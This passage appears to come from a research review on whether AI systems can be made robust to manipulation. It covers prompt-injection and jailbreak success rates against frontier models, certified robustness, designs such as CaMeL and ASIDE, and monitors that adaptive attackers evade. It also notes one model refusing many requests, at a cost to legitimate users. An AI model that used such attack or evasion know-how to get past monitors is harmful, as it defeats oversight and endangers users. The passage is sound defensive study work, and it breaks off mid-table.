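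Fixed tests can also make progress look faster than it is, because they often consist of attacks that worked on older models. On OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it expected earlier models to score low on its fixed jailbreak tests because it had designed the prompts to beat them. Half of those prompts provide a partial check, because they came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Astra refused most of that half, so at least some of the improvement seems to extend beyond the attacks it trained on.

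### Prompt injection in frontier models

A public competition avoids some of these problems, because people can change their attacks as they go. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. An attempt generally succeeded only if it made the model carry out a harmful action without revealing it in its reply to the user. Competitors succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

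More capable models were at best slightly harder to manipulate. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and the success rate of attacks on it was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Among Anthropic's models, attacks succeeded less often as capability rose, from 1.3% of the time for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

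They also tried each successful attack on other models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A robust model seems to resist the simpler attacks, but the few that still beat it exploit a weakness most models share. CAISI, a US government centre that helped with the analysis, makes the same point about how attacks transfer between models in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

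Successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, but nobody broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios. The competitors could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so a real-world attacker would probably do worse.

In another test, attacks succeeded far more often when they could be repeated. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The much lower observed rate at a hundred suggests that some situations are easy to exploit while others withstand many attempts.

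How easily a model can be manipulated also depends on the task. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in one coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, without added safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. A single robustness score can therefore be misleading.

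Newer versions have generally done better on Gray Swan's benchmark, which reuses successful attacks from its competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is 6.5% for Fable 5, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI reports a fall from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a nearly identical set of attacks.

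But the benchmark is a collection of known attacks. In July 2026 The Decoder gave the figures for Opus 5 and Fable 5 as 2.0% and 2.8%, less than half the figures Anthropic published in September. Between the two reports, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic also began testing the models with a filter that passes some requests to an older model, but for Fable 5 the attacks that reached the older model succeeded slightly less often than the rest. The new scenarios and attacks are therefore the more likely reason for the increase.

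Anthropic's tests with stronger attackers are much less reassuring. In the coding tests, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Gray Swan later trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded against models with reasoning turned on and without Anthropic's injection detectors.

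| Model | Coding, first attacker | Coding, stronger attacker | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 19.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7 | 86.9 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7 | 90.9 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3 | 56.9 | 0.1 | 2.6 |

Against Opus 5 in coding, the attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 90.9% only because the attacker had improved. A developer who had run only the first test would have thought the model fairly safe. Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive because the attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test, but the first attacker had that advantage too and did far worse.

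More capable models were not consistently more robust. Sonnet 5, which Anthropic ranks below its recent Opus and Mythos models in capability, was the most robust of the four models in coding and browsing, but one of the two least robust in computer use.

However, the coding results don't prove that capability makes models easier to attack. In the stronger test, Anthropic's cybersecurity filter sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may be very robust, but those requests were not a fair sample because the filter had selected them. Some attacks did succeed against Opus 5 and Fable 5 themselves, which had the same kind of filter.

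With Anthropic's injection detectors turned on, the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 56.9% to 12.8%, but at least one attack still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

### Jailbreaks in frontier models

Franco's study of jailbreaks used an automated attacker and covered 7,826 harmful requests. Franco counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful. The attacker used two kinds of attack on all three models. One tries once to persuade the model, and the other keeps revising the request in response to the model's answers.

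| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single persuasive request | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated revision | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fable 5 clearly resisted attacks better than the older Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, resisted them worst. Franco had used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increase in successful attacks. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the revising attack succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5 on requests related to child safety, and a stronger attacker should not have lowered the success rate in any category.

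Part of Fable 5's advantage came from not answering, as it responded to only 56% of the attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Withholding an answer protects against harm, but less selectively than recognising what a request is for, and it may turn away legitimate users. Among answered attempts, the revising attack succeeded at similar rates against all three models (10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1). Single persuasive requests still succeeded at different rates (3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1), so Fable 5.1 does seem to have become easier to persuade.

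Anthropic's own tests support the same conclusion. The system card reports that the model behind Fable 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Yet it is the company's most robust model against prompt injection on Gray Swan's benchmark. A new version can therefore get better at resisting one kind of manipulation while getting worse at resisting the other, so the two probably don't depend on a single ability that grows with scale.

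Extra attempts also helped the attacker less with jailbreaks than with injection. Most successful jailbreaks came within one or two revisions. Against Fable 5.1, more than half of the revising attack's successes came at the first step.

### A higher price, and who pays it

Attacks that search using the target's weights cost more against larger models, mainly because those models cost more to run. Size alone gives little protection against ready-made templates, but training has almost eliminated their success against the frontier models that Franco tested. Attackers who adapt often need more attempts against newer models, but a new version can be easier to manipulate than the previous one, and a better attacker can erase most of an apparent gain. Scale has not eliminated the vulnerability to any of these attacks.

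Making a model harder to manipulate can be useful even if some attacks still succeed. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of injection attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 of them, instead of 18, for an even chance of succeeding at least once. That difference could be decisive if each attempt risked detection, but not if the attacker can practise in private.

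An attacker may also be able to reuse the same injection against many victims. Anthropic points out that a single email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that follows its hidden instruction. If finding a reliable injection takes weeks, the attacker can spread that effort over all the victims. Developers therefore have to make attacks hard to reuse as well as hard to find.

These results are evidence that making models bigger will not by itself make them robust to manipulation, but they are much weaker evidence that machine learning cannot do so. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to training against automated attackers. If that is right, a learned system became harder to manipulate through training designed for that purpose.

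## The case that manipulation can be overcome in the long run

Training against automated attackers has made some language models harder to manipulate, but it can't rule out that a better attacker will succeed. Some researchers expect to do more in the long run, and hope to prove that whole classes of attack will fail, as cryptographers do.

### The comparison with cryptography

Nicolas Papernot, then a research scientist at Google Brain, argued at a workshop that developers can secure machine learning systematically because they can express much of it mathematically, according to *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, a chapter of the proceedings that the US National Academies published in 2019. Papernot compared machine learning to cryptography, which has the same advantage but, in Papernot's account, made no progress until researchers formally specified the contest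 between attacker and defender.

A standard definition of secure encryption illustrates what such a specification provides. The attacker chooses two messages, the defender encrypts one at random, and the attacker has to say which one. The encryption is secure if no attacker with a feasible amount of computation can do noticeably better than guessing, which succeeds half the time. This definition doesn't mention any particular attack, so a proof that a cipher meets it also covers attacks that nobody has invented, provided the underlying mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

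Researchers protecting neural networks had mostly taken the opposite approach, blocking attacks they knew about. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told another workshop in December 2018 that researchers had proposed more than 100 defences in 18 months and that none was sufficient, according to the National Academies' *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems* (2019).

Machine learning already has a cryptography-style definition of security for images, because the error rate under attack doesn't depend on how an attacker finds a harmful change. Papernot wanted equally precise definitions for other security and privacy requirements.

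Wenke Lee, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, objected that an attacker may not respect the limits that a proof assumes. An attacker could use an input that the model hasn't learned to handle because it is quite unlike the training examples. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who had presented such proofs at the workshop, agreed that they held only for a specific kind of threat, but said that a system can still perform well when the assumptions don't exactly match reality. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Washington University said it was still unclear whether anyone could validate such approximate models, though they might be useful against real attacks.

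Lee's objection applies to cryptography too, because a perfect cipher does not protect against someone who steals the key. But a cipher works the same way whatever the message means, so it protects a photograph and a bank statement equally well. A classifier's output has to depend on meaning, and its designers have to decide which changes to an input should leave that output the same. Papernot acknowledged a similar difference when the workshop's chair asked whether machine learning could follow cryptography's path. He said that a guarantee for one use may not transfer to another, so a robust vision model might not lead to a robust malware detector.

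Lee also said that people can't reason about how robust a model is if they can't explain it. The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) records that Papernot thought the workshop was putting too much emphasis on explanation. Developers use neural networks for some tasks because nobody knows how to write a program to do them, and people's explanations of their own decisions are often wrong. One of Kolter's methods is a more direct answer to Lee, because it proves that a classifier is robust without anyone having to understand how it works.

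### A guarantee against small changes

That method is randomised smoothing, which provides certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change to an input within a stated size can alter the output. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a more robust one as follows:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add different random noise to each.
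2. Classify every noisy copy with the original classifier.
3. Give the most common answer.

With two possible answers, no change smaller than R can alter the result, where

R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value, on a scale from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). The share of noisy copies that get the winning answer is p, and p must be above one half. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 because a standard normal variable has a 99% chance of falling below 2.33. R is a distance, calculated by squaring the change to each colour value, adding the squares and taking the square root.

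Suppose s is 0.5 and 99% of the noisy copies get the answer "cat". Then R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If only 60% of the copies got that answer, R would be about 0.13.

The proof relies on noisy copies of two similar pictures looking much alike. If an attacker moves the picture a distance d, the classifier still receives many of the same noisy pictures as before. Cohen and colleagues showed that the classifier that loses the most votes for a given d is one that divides all possible pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Its vote for "cat" falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/s). In the example, the vote falls from 99% to 91% at a distance of 0.5, to 63% at 1, and to 50% at 1.16. Every other classifier with the same initial vote does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for all of them. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger distance from the vote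 alone.

A distance of 1.16 is small for a photograph. An attacker could use it to change one pixel completely, but spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, it would move each colour value by less than one of its 255 steps. The random noise is far larger.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower figure. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still uses the same formula, with 10,000 noisy copies of each picture and a 0.1% risk of overestimating p. If the lower figure is below one half, the classifier declines to answer. With noise of 0.25, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies supports a distance of only about 0.80. Using 100,000 copies would raise this to about 0.95.

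Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a system classifies correctly, with a guarantee that no change to the picture within a given distance would alter the classification. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues achieved 49% at a distance of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. The larger distances required more noise, which reduced the classifier's ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

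### Progress since 2018

Kolter's earlier method tracked how far a small change to a picture could move the values inside a network, and trained the network to give the right answer even in the worst case. The National Academies record Kolter as saying that this gave about 46% provable accuracy on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. That figure seems to be the error rate, which *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), the paper on this work, gives as 46.1%. The provable accuracy was therefore about 54%.

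The table compares the 2018 results on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, with results from 2026. A cascade is a series of networks, each handling the pictures that the earlier ones could not certify.

| Largest permitted change | 2018, one network | 2018, cascade | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 to every colour value | 54% | 64% | 65% |
| 8/255 to every colour value | 22% | 29% | 36% |
| Total distance of 36/255 | 52% | 59% | 82% |

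The 2026 figures in the top two rows come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), which also lists a specialised network that reaches 40% in the middle row. The last figure comes from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026).

Progress has therefore been very uneven. In Kolter's original setting, the best 2026 result is only slightly better than the 2018 cascade. But the last row shows a large improvement, even though the 2018 researchers chose a distance of 36/255 to allow roughly the same volume of altered pictures as a change of 2/255 to every colour value.

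Hu and colleagues got this improvement by limiting how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If a network can't stretch distances at all, and its score for a picture is 0.3 above the boundary between two answers, the attacker has to move the picture by at least 0.3 to change the answer. Ordinary networks rarely allow a useful guarantee, because the stretching multiplies from layer to layer. With ten layers that might each double a distance, the guaranteed distance for the same score would be 0.3/1,024, or about 0.0003. Hu and colleagues built their network from operations that preserve distance, so they could stack many layers and still guarantee a useful distance.

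Their results also give some support to relying on scale. Doubling the network to 512 million weights raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.2% to 81.7% when they added generated pictures to the training data. On ImageNet, doubling it to about 2 billion weights raised certified accuracy from 40.3% to 41.2% for the same small distance. Earlier networks with this kind of guarantee had soon stopped improving as they grew. But at a distance of 1, the larger network certified only 22.4% of ImageNet pictures, below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues had reached with smoothing in 2019. Smoothing, however, needs thousands of runs per picture and leaves a small risk of error, whereas Hu and colleagues' guarantee is certain and takes one run.

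Smoothing has also improved. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 32.7% on ImageNet at a distance of 1.5, and 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.75, which is about five times the distance in the last row of the table.

Making a network provably resistant to attack often lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Melis and colleagues trained one network to withstand attacks, without trying to make its resistance provable, and then used it to teach a second network that they could certify. The teacher classified 88.7% of ordinary pictures correctly and 72.4% under a strong set of attacks that made changes of up to 2/255. But their verification program could not prove any of the first ten pictures safe within 1,000 seconds each. The student classified 79.2% of ordinary pictures correctly and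 68.4% under the same attacks, and the program proved 65.1% safe. An attacker with unlimited skill could therefore reduce the student's accuracy to somewhere between 65.1% and 68.4%, but nobody knows how far such an attacker could reduce the teacher's.

### Guarantees for text

Certified robustness depends on a measure of distance that matches what should count as a harmless change. In pictures, changing every pixel slightly leaves a cat looking like a cat. In text, "pay the invoice" and "don't pay the invoice" differ by one word and call for opposite actions, while "settle the attached bill" shares only one word with the first and means the same. Guaranteeing that no one-word change affects the output would force a model to ignore the word "don't", and it still wouldn't protect against an attacker who rephrased the whole sentence.

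Attackers often don't start from a harmless text. A stranger who emails someone's AI agent can write every word of the message, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

Researchers can still prove narrower claims about text. Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, considered an attacker who adds up to a fixed number of tokens to the end of a harmful request to get past a safety filter. Their defence checks the full prompt, then removes tokens from the end one at a time and checks each shortened version. If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens, one of the 21 versions must be the original request, so the defence blocks the prompt whenever the filter would have blocked the original. An attacker can get round this guarantee by rewording the request, and checking more versions of an innocent request makes a false alarm more likely.

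The same difficulty arises with pictures once the attacker can make more than tiny changes. A few stickers on a stop sign may be a large change by any measure of distance, but a driver would still recognise the sign. Vorobeychik said at the workshop that researchers had no good models of meaning in perception, and *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* ends by calling for a better description of the changes that a network should withstand. Kolter suggested that a model trained to generate realistic pictures might provide that description, but added that such models are themselves open to attack.

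Lee's objection is therefore much stronger for language models than for image classifiers. The proofs are sound, but nobody has found a mathematical description of "the same meaning" that would let them cover most of what an attacker can write.

### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Another approach avoids this problem by limiting what a text can cause an agent to do, whatever the text means. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, proposed a system of this kind called CaMeL. Suppose that a user asks an agent to find the plumber's latest invoice and pay it. CaMeL handles the request roughly like this:

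1. A language model that receives only the user's request writes a short program: find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
2. A conventional program, the interpreter, runs those steps.
3. When a step involves reading the email, another language model extracts the amount and account number. It has no tools, so it can't send messages or make payments.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from, and checks it against security rules before using any tool.

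If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank statements, the program won't forward them, because it has no such step and the email can't add one. An attacker could still put a false account number in the invoice. The interpreter would have a record that the number came from an email, so a rule could require the user to approve any payment to an account that is not in the address book.

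CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan and that data can't go where the rules forbid, even if neither language model recognises an attack. But it doesn't ensure that the information is true. If the user only wants a summary and a web page causes the reading model to write a misleading one, CaMeL has no forbidden action to block. People also have to write suitable rules. Rules that are too loose let attacks through, and rules that are too strict make the agent ask for approval so often that users may stop reading the requests.

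The guarantee makes the agent somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Some loss is hard to avoid. If a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a list in a colleague's email, the email has to determine the agent's steps, which CaMeL prevents.

CaMeL's program code can also have weaknesses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the plans use a restricted form of the programming language Python, which makes it difficult to prove in advance where information can flow. One problem is how Python handles errors. If a plan stops with an error only when a secret number is above 1,000, anyone who can tell that it stopped learns something about the number. The paper still considers CaMeL more precise than a sandbox, which limits a program's access to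 the rest of a computer. A sandbox that permits email can't stop an injected instruction from sending secrets in a plausible message, but CaMeL can check where the message's contents came from.

*SPA* (2026) extends this approach to more realistic agents that keep information from one request to the next. Suppose an agent saves notes on a stranger's email on Monday, and the user asks it to act on those notes on Tuesday. If the system has lost the record of where the notes came from, it can treat an injected instruction in them as trusted text. *SPA* therefore controls information across requests, and it adapts AgentDojo to include such tasks.

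*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) puts the limits in the operating system. seL4 is a kernel, the core program of an operating system, and has a computer-checked proof that its code meets its specification. The agent runs in a separate compartment with permission to use only certain functions. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs. The principle comes from the 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder that Papernot recommended as a model for secure machine learning. The seL4 researchers also replaced the agent with a script that simulated an attacker in complete control of it. This let them examine what a manipulated agent could do without having to predict how often manipulation would succeed. But an agent that is allowed to make payments can still pay the wrong person.

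This work gives good reason for optimism about security, because developers can prevent some kinds of harm even if language models always remain easy to fool. The protection comes from ordinary program code that people wrote, so the work doesn't support the claim that learning alone is enough, except in the broadest sense of "alone". It also doesn't show that a system must reason about its own behaviour, since CaMeL's interpreter applies fixed rules without judging whether the agent has made a mistake.

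### Marking data inside the network

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the network itself. A language model normally gives a token the same embedding, a list of numbers, whether the token is in an instruction or a document. *ASIDE* rotates the embedding of every token in a document by 90 degrees, splitting the list into pairs and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The rotation preserves the relationships between the words in the document, but lets the network distinguish documents from instructions at its first layer.

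Zverev and colleagues applied this to six open models with 7 to 13 billion weights and trained them on ordinary examples of following instructions, none of which contained attacks. On average, the success rate of injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. The models remained about as useful as before. Results varied widely between models, and on the second benchmark the rate for Llama 2 7B rose from 45.3% to 50.2%.

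They also checked that the rotation was responsible. When they gave injected text the embeddings normally used for instructions, one of the models obeyed it almost twice as often. A rival design, in which the model learns during training how to mark the data, did little better on average than an ordinary model with written markers.

Unlike CaMeL, ASIDE doesn't guarantee anything. The network still determines how to respond to text that it recognises as data, and it sometimes follows instructions in that text. The tests used standard attacks on single requests, so an attack designed specifically for ASIDE might do much better, as happened with the published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. The surrounding software also has to identify which text is data, which is easy for an email program but harder for a general assistant.

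ASIDE is compatible with machine learning alone as defined here. People designed the rotation, but it does no reasoning. It is part of the network's layout, and training determines how the network uses it. Because ASIDE works inside the model, developers could combine it with a system like CaMeL.

### Whether the weakness is inherent

Some researchers think adversarial inputs are unavoidable for mathematical reasons. Their argument starts from the geometry of inputs with many dimensions, such as pictures, in which each colour value is one dimension.

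Suppose that inputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, and that a classifier errs on 0.1% of them. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, however the errors are arranged, at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 3.09 of an error, and at least 99% within 5.42. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a typical input would have a length of about 388, and a change of 5.42 would be 1.4% of that. No arrangement of the errors can therefore protect nearly every input from such small changes, the way putting them all in one block did in the earlier example of inputs numbered from 1 to 1,000,000.

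Making the classifier more accurate helps little. If the error rate fell a thousandfold, to one in a million, half of all inputs would still lie within a distance of 4.75 from an error. This would explain why a system that is excellent on average can be fragile in the worst case.

Gilmer and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018). They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on millions of random points, but they could still find points it misclassified. A simple rule that measures a point's distance from the centre would never make an error. The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, so it doesn't show that every classifier must be vulnerable.

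The argument also depends on inputs being spread out as the theorem requires. Real photographs are not, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and most combinations of colours look like random noise. More dimensions don't necessarily make the problem worse either. If each pixel becomes a block of four identical pixels, the picture has four times as many dimensions, but the distance between any two such pictures doubles. Cohen and colleagues similarly point out that larger pictures can tolerate more noise before their contents become unrecognisable. Certified networks already avoid the weakness on most CIFAR-10 pictures when the changes are small enough.

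Andrew Ilyas instead traces the cause to the data, which he argues contain useful but fragile patterns that networks rely on. To test this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), he and his colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that a network would misclassify it, then relabelled the picture to match the mistake. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified about 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, when guessing would give 10%. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained information that also helps to identify real cats.

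Under this theory, a network rewarded only for average accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the answer, however fragile. If developers also penalise it for errors under attack, training discourages it from using fragile patterns, but it loses some accuracy. Hu and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network reached 92.7% accuracy on unaltered images, which suggests that this loss can become fairly small, at least when attackers make only tiny changes. The theory may not explain every adversarial input, because Preetum Nakkiran showed in a 2019 reply that an attacker can also construct ones that contain no fragile but predictive patterns.

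At the 2018 workshop, someone asked Song why researchers concentrated on defences instead of asking why the underlying technology was flawed. Song answered that deep learning systems don't learn the right representations, and described one case in which a better design had solved the problem. Researchers built networks that learn to solve a task by reducing it to smaller versions of itself, and could then prove that the learned program was correct for inputs of any length. To check a program that adds numbers column by column, they would need to test only 200 cases (every pair of digits, with and without a carry) and check that it moves correctly from one column to the next. A program proved correct in this way has no adversarial inputs. But the proof needs an exact definition of the right answer, and there isn't one for a request such as "ignore anything suspicious in my email".

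## Whether self-monitoring makes a system harder to manipulate

A user who tells an agent to ignore anything suspicious in an email relies on the agent to notice when something is wrong. Some people who want AI systems to monitor their own behaviour expect this ability to protect against manipulation. If they are right, a lack of self-monitoring could explain both why current systems are easy to manipulate and why they fall short of general AI.

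Attackers usually try to get a system to do something its task doesn't call for. A monitor could detect the mismatch, stop the action and refer it to a person, much like the interruption reflex that Schneier and Raghavan describe. It might only have to detect that a request to pay a new account came from a stranger, without understanding the attack. Chuprov and colleagues also expect that a system able to examine its own weaknesses could reject suspicious inputs.

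But an opponent may be able to fool the monitor too. Chuprov and colleagues discuss systems in which one model signals that another's answer needs correcting. They concede that the signalling model also makes mistakes, as people do when they monitor themselves.

### When the system and its monitor fail together

Suppose an attack fools a system on 10% of attempts, and its monitor misses 10% of attempts. If the two failures are independent, both happen on 1% of attempts. If the monitor misses exactly the attempts that fool the system, both happen on 10%, and the monitor is useless. With these failure rates, the share of attempts on which both fail is

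0.01 + 0.09r

where r is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide.

Language models tend to be wrong on the same questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If a system and its monitor had the same correlation, the formula above implies that both would fail on about 4.5% of attempts, more than four times as often as if their failures were independent.

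Adding more monitors of the same kind would not help much. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of n models as n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which gives only 2.2 for the nine models. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

Better models may not solve this problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and warns that people may come to rely on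 AI oversight just as its failures become more correlated.

Comparing models in pairs can also underestimate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, although the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%. To see how this can happen, suppose three monitors each miss half of all attacks, and each pair misses a quarter in common. All three might miss the same quarter, or there might be no attack that all three miss.

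These studies measured ordinary mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks. The prompt injection competition described earlier provides more direct evidence. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. A monitor that was equally easy to fool would miss about half or more of the attacks that beat the agent. But the same text might not fool both, because the monitor judges an instruction and doesn't have to carry it out.

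A monitor also has to avoid interrupting ordinary work. Suppose one email in 1,000 contains an attack, and a monitor catches 90% of attacks but also stops 1% of innocent emails. In 100,000 emails, it would catch 90 attacks and raise 999 false alarms. A person who had to review every stopped email would soon learn that the right decision was nearly always to let it through.

### How an adaptive attacker makes the failures coincide

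Even if a system and its monitor fail independently on ordinary attacks, an attacker can look for inputs that fool both. In the first example, these make up 1% of attempts, so an attacker making random attempts would need 69 of them for an even chance of success, compared with 7 without the monitor. But once the attacker finds an input that reliably fools both, the monitor no longer protects against it. An attacker who knows how the monitor works can also search for such an input directly.

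In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial pictures. Two of the methods trained a network to recognise such pictures, and each caught about 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks to fool both the classifier and the detector. These succeeded every time, and altered the digits only about 10% more than the earlier attacks had.

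They defeated all ten methods. Five made the classifier no harder to attack, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple pictures. Some failed even against attackers who did not adapt to them. On small colour photographs, the two detectors that had done well on digits had to reject 40% of ordinary pictures to catch 70% of attacks.

Those were small image networks, and a modern language model may be a much better monitor. In Anthropic's coding tests, injection detectors stopped most of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1, but an attacker given 200 attempts still got through at least once in most scenarios. So a monitor helps most when attackers get few attempts or risk something each time they fail.

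### Filtering bad contributions to training

Chuprov and colleagues offer an experiment on federated learning as evidence. In federated learning, each client, such as a hospital, trains a copy of a shared model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server can exclude changes that look wrong before combining the rest.

Chuprov and colleagues compared six rules for combining clients' changes to a shared model over 20 rounds of training on retinal scans. Four of the 20 clients trained on scans whose labels were all wrong. Two of the rules failed to exclude all four bad clients in some rounds, and the model ended with a higher loss under those two than under the others. The model learned fastest with a rule based on PID control, an engineering method that uses past errors as well as current ones. Its best limit for excluding clients was 2.5 standard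 deviations.

A much simpler rule shows why several bad clients are harder to exclude than one. Suppose that honest clients send a change of +1, bad ones send −1, and the server excludes anything more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average. With one bad client among 20, the average is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.44, so the bad client is 4.4 standard deviations away and the server excludes it. With four bad clients among 20, the average falls to 0.6 and the standard deviation rises to 0.8, so each bad client is only 2 standard deviations away and the server keeps them all.

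The experiment is good evidence that the choice of filter matters, but weak evidence that self-monitoring prevents manipulation. The four bad clients did not adapt to the filter, and the server was checking other computers' contributions, not its own reasoning. *InteFL Framework* (Korobeinikov, Zatsarenko and colleagues, 2026) proposes systems that change how they combine contributions when conditions change, including during an attack. Testing such a system against an opponent that also adapts would come closer to settling the question.

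### Longer reasoning as a defence

A language model may also detect an attack without a separate monitor, if it has time to think about what it has been asked to do. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI by letting two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer, without training them against the attacks or telling them what kind to expect.

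In some of the tests, a model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker had written to make it give a particular wrong answer. In others, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained the attacker's instructions. In most of the tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

Forty human testers then tried to get o1-preview to break its rules on harmful content. They did not know which of five levels of reasoning the model was using. The researchers collected 20 successful prompts at each level and tried them at the other four.

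| Level of reasoning | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
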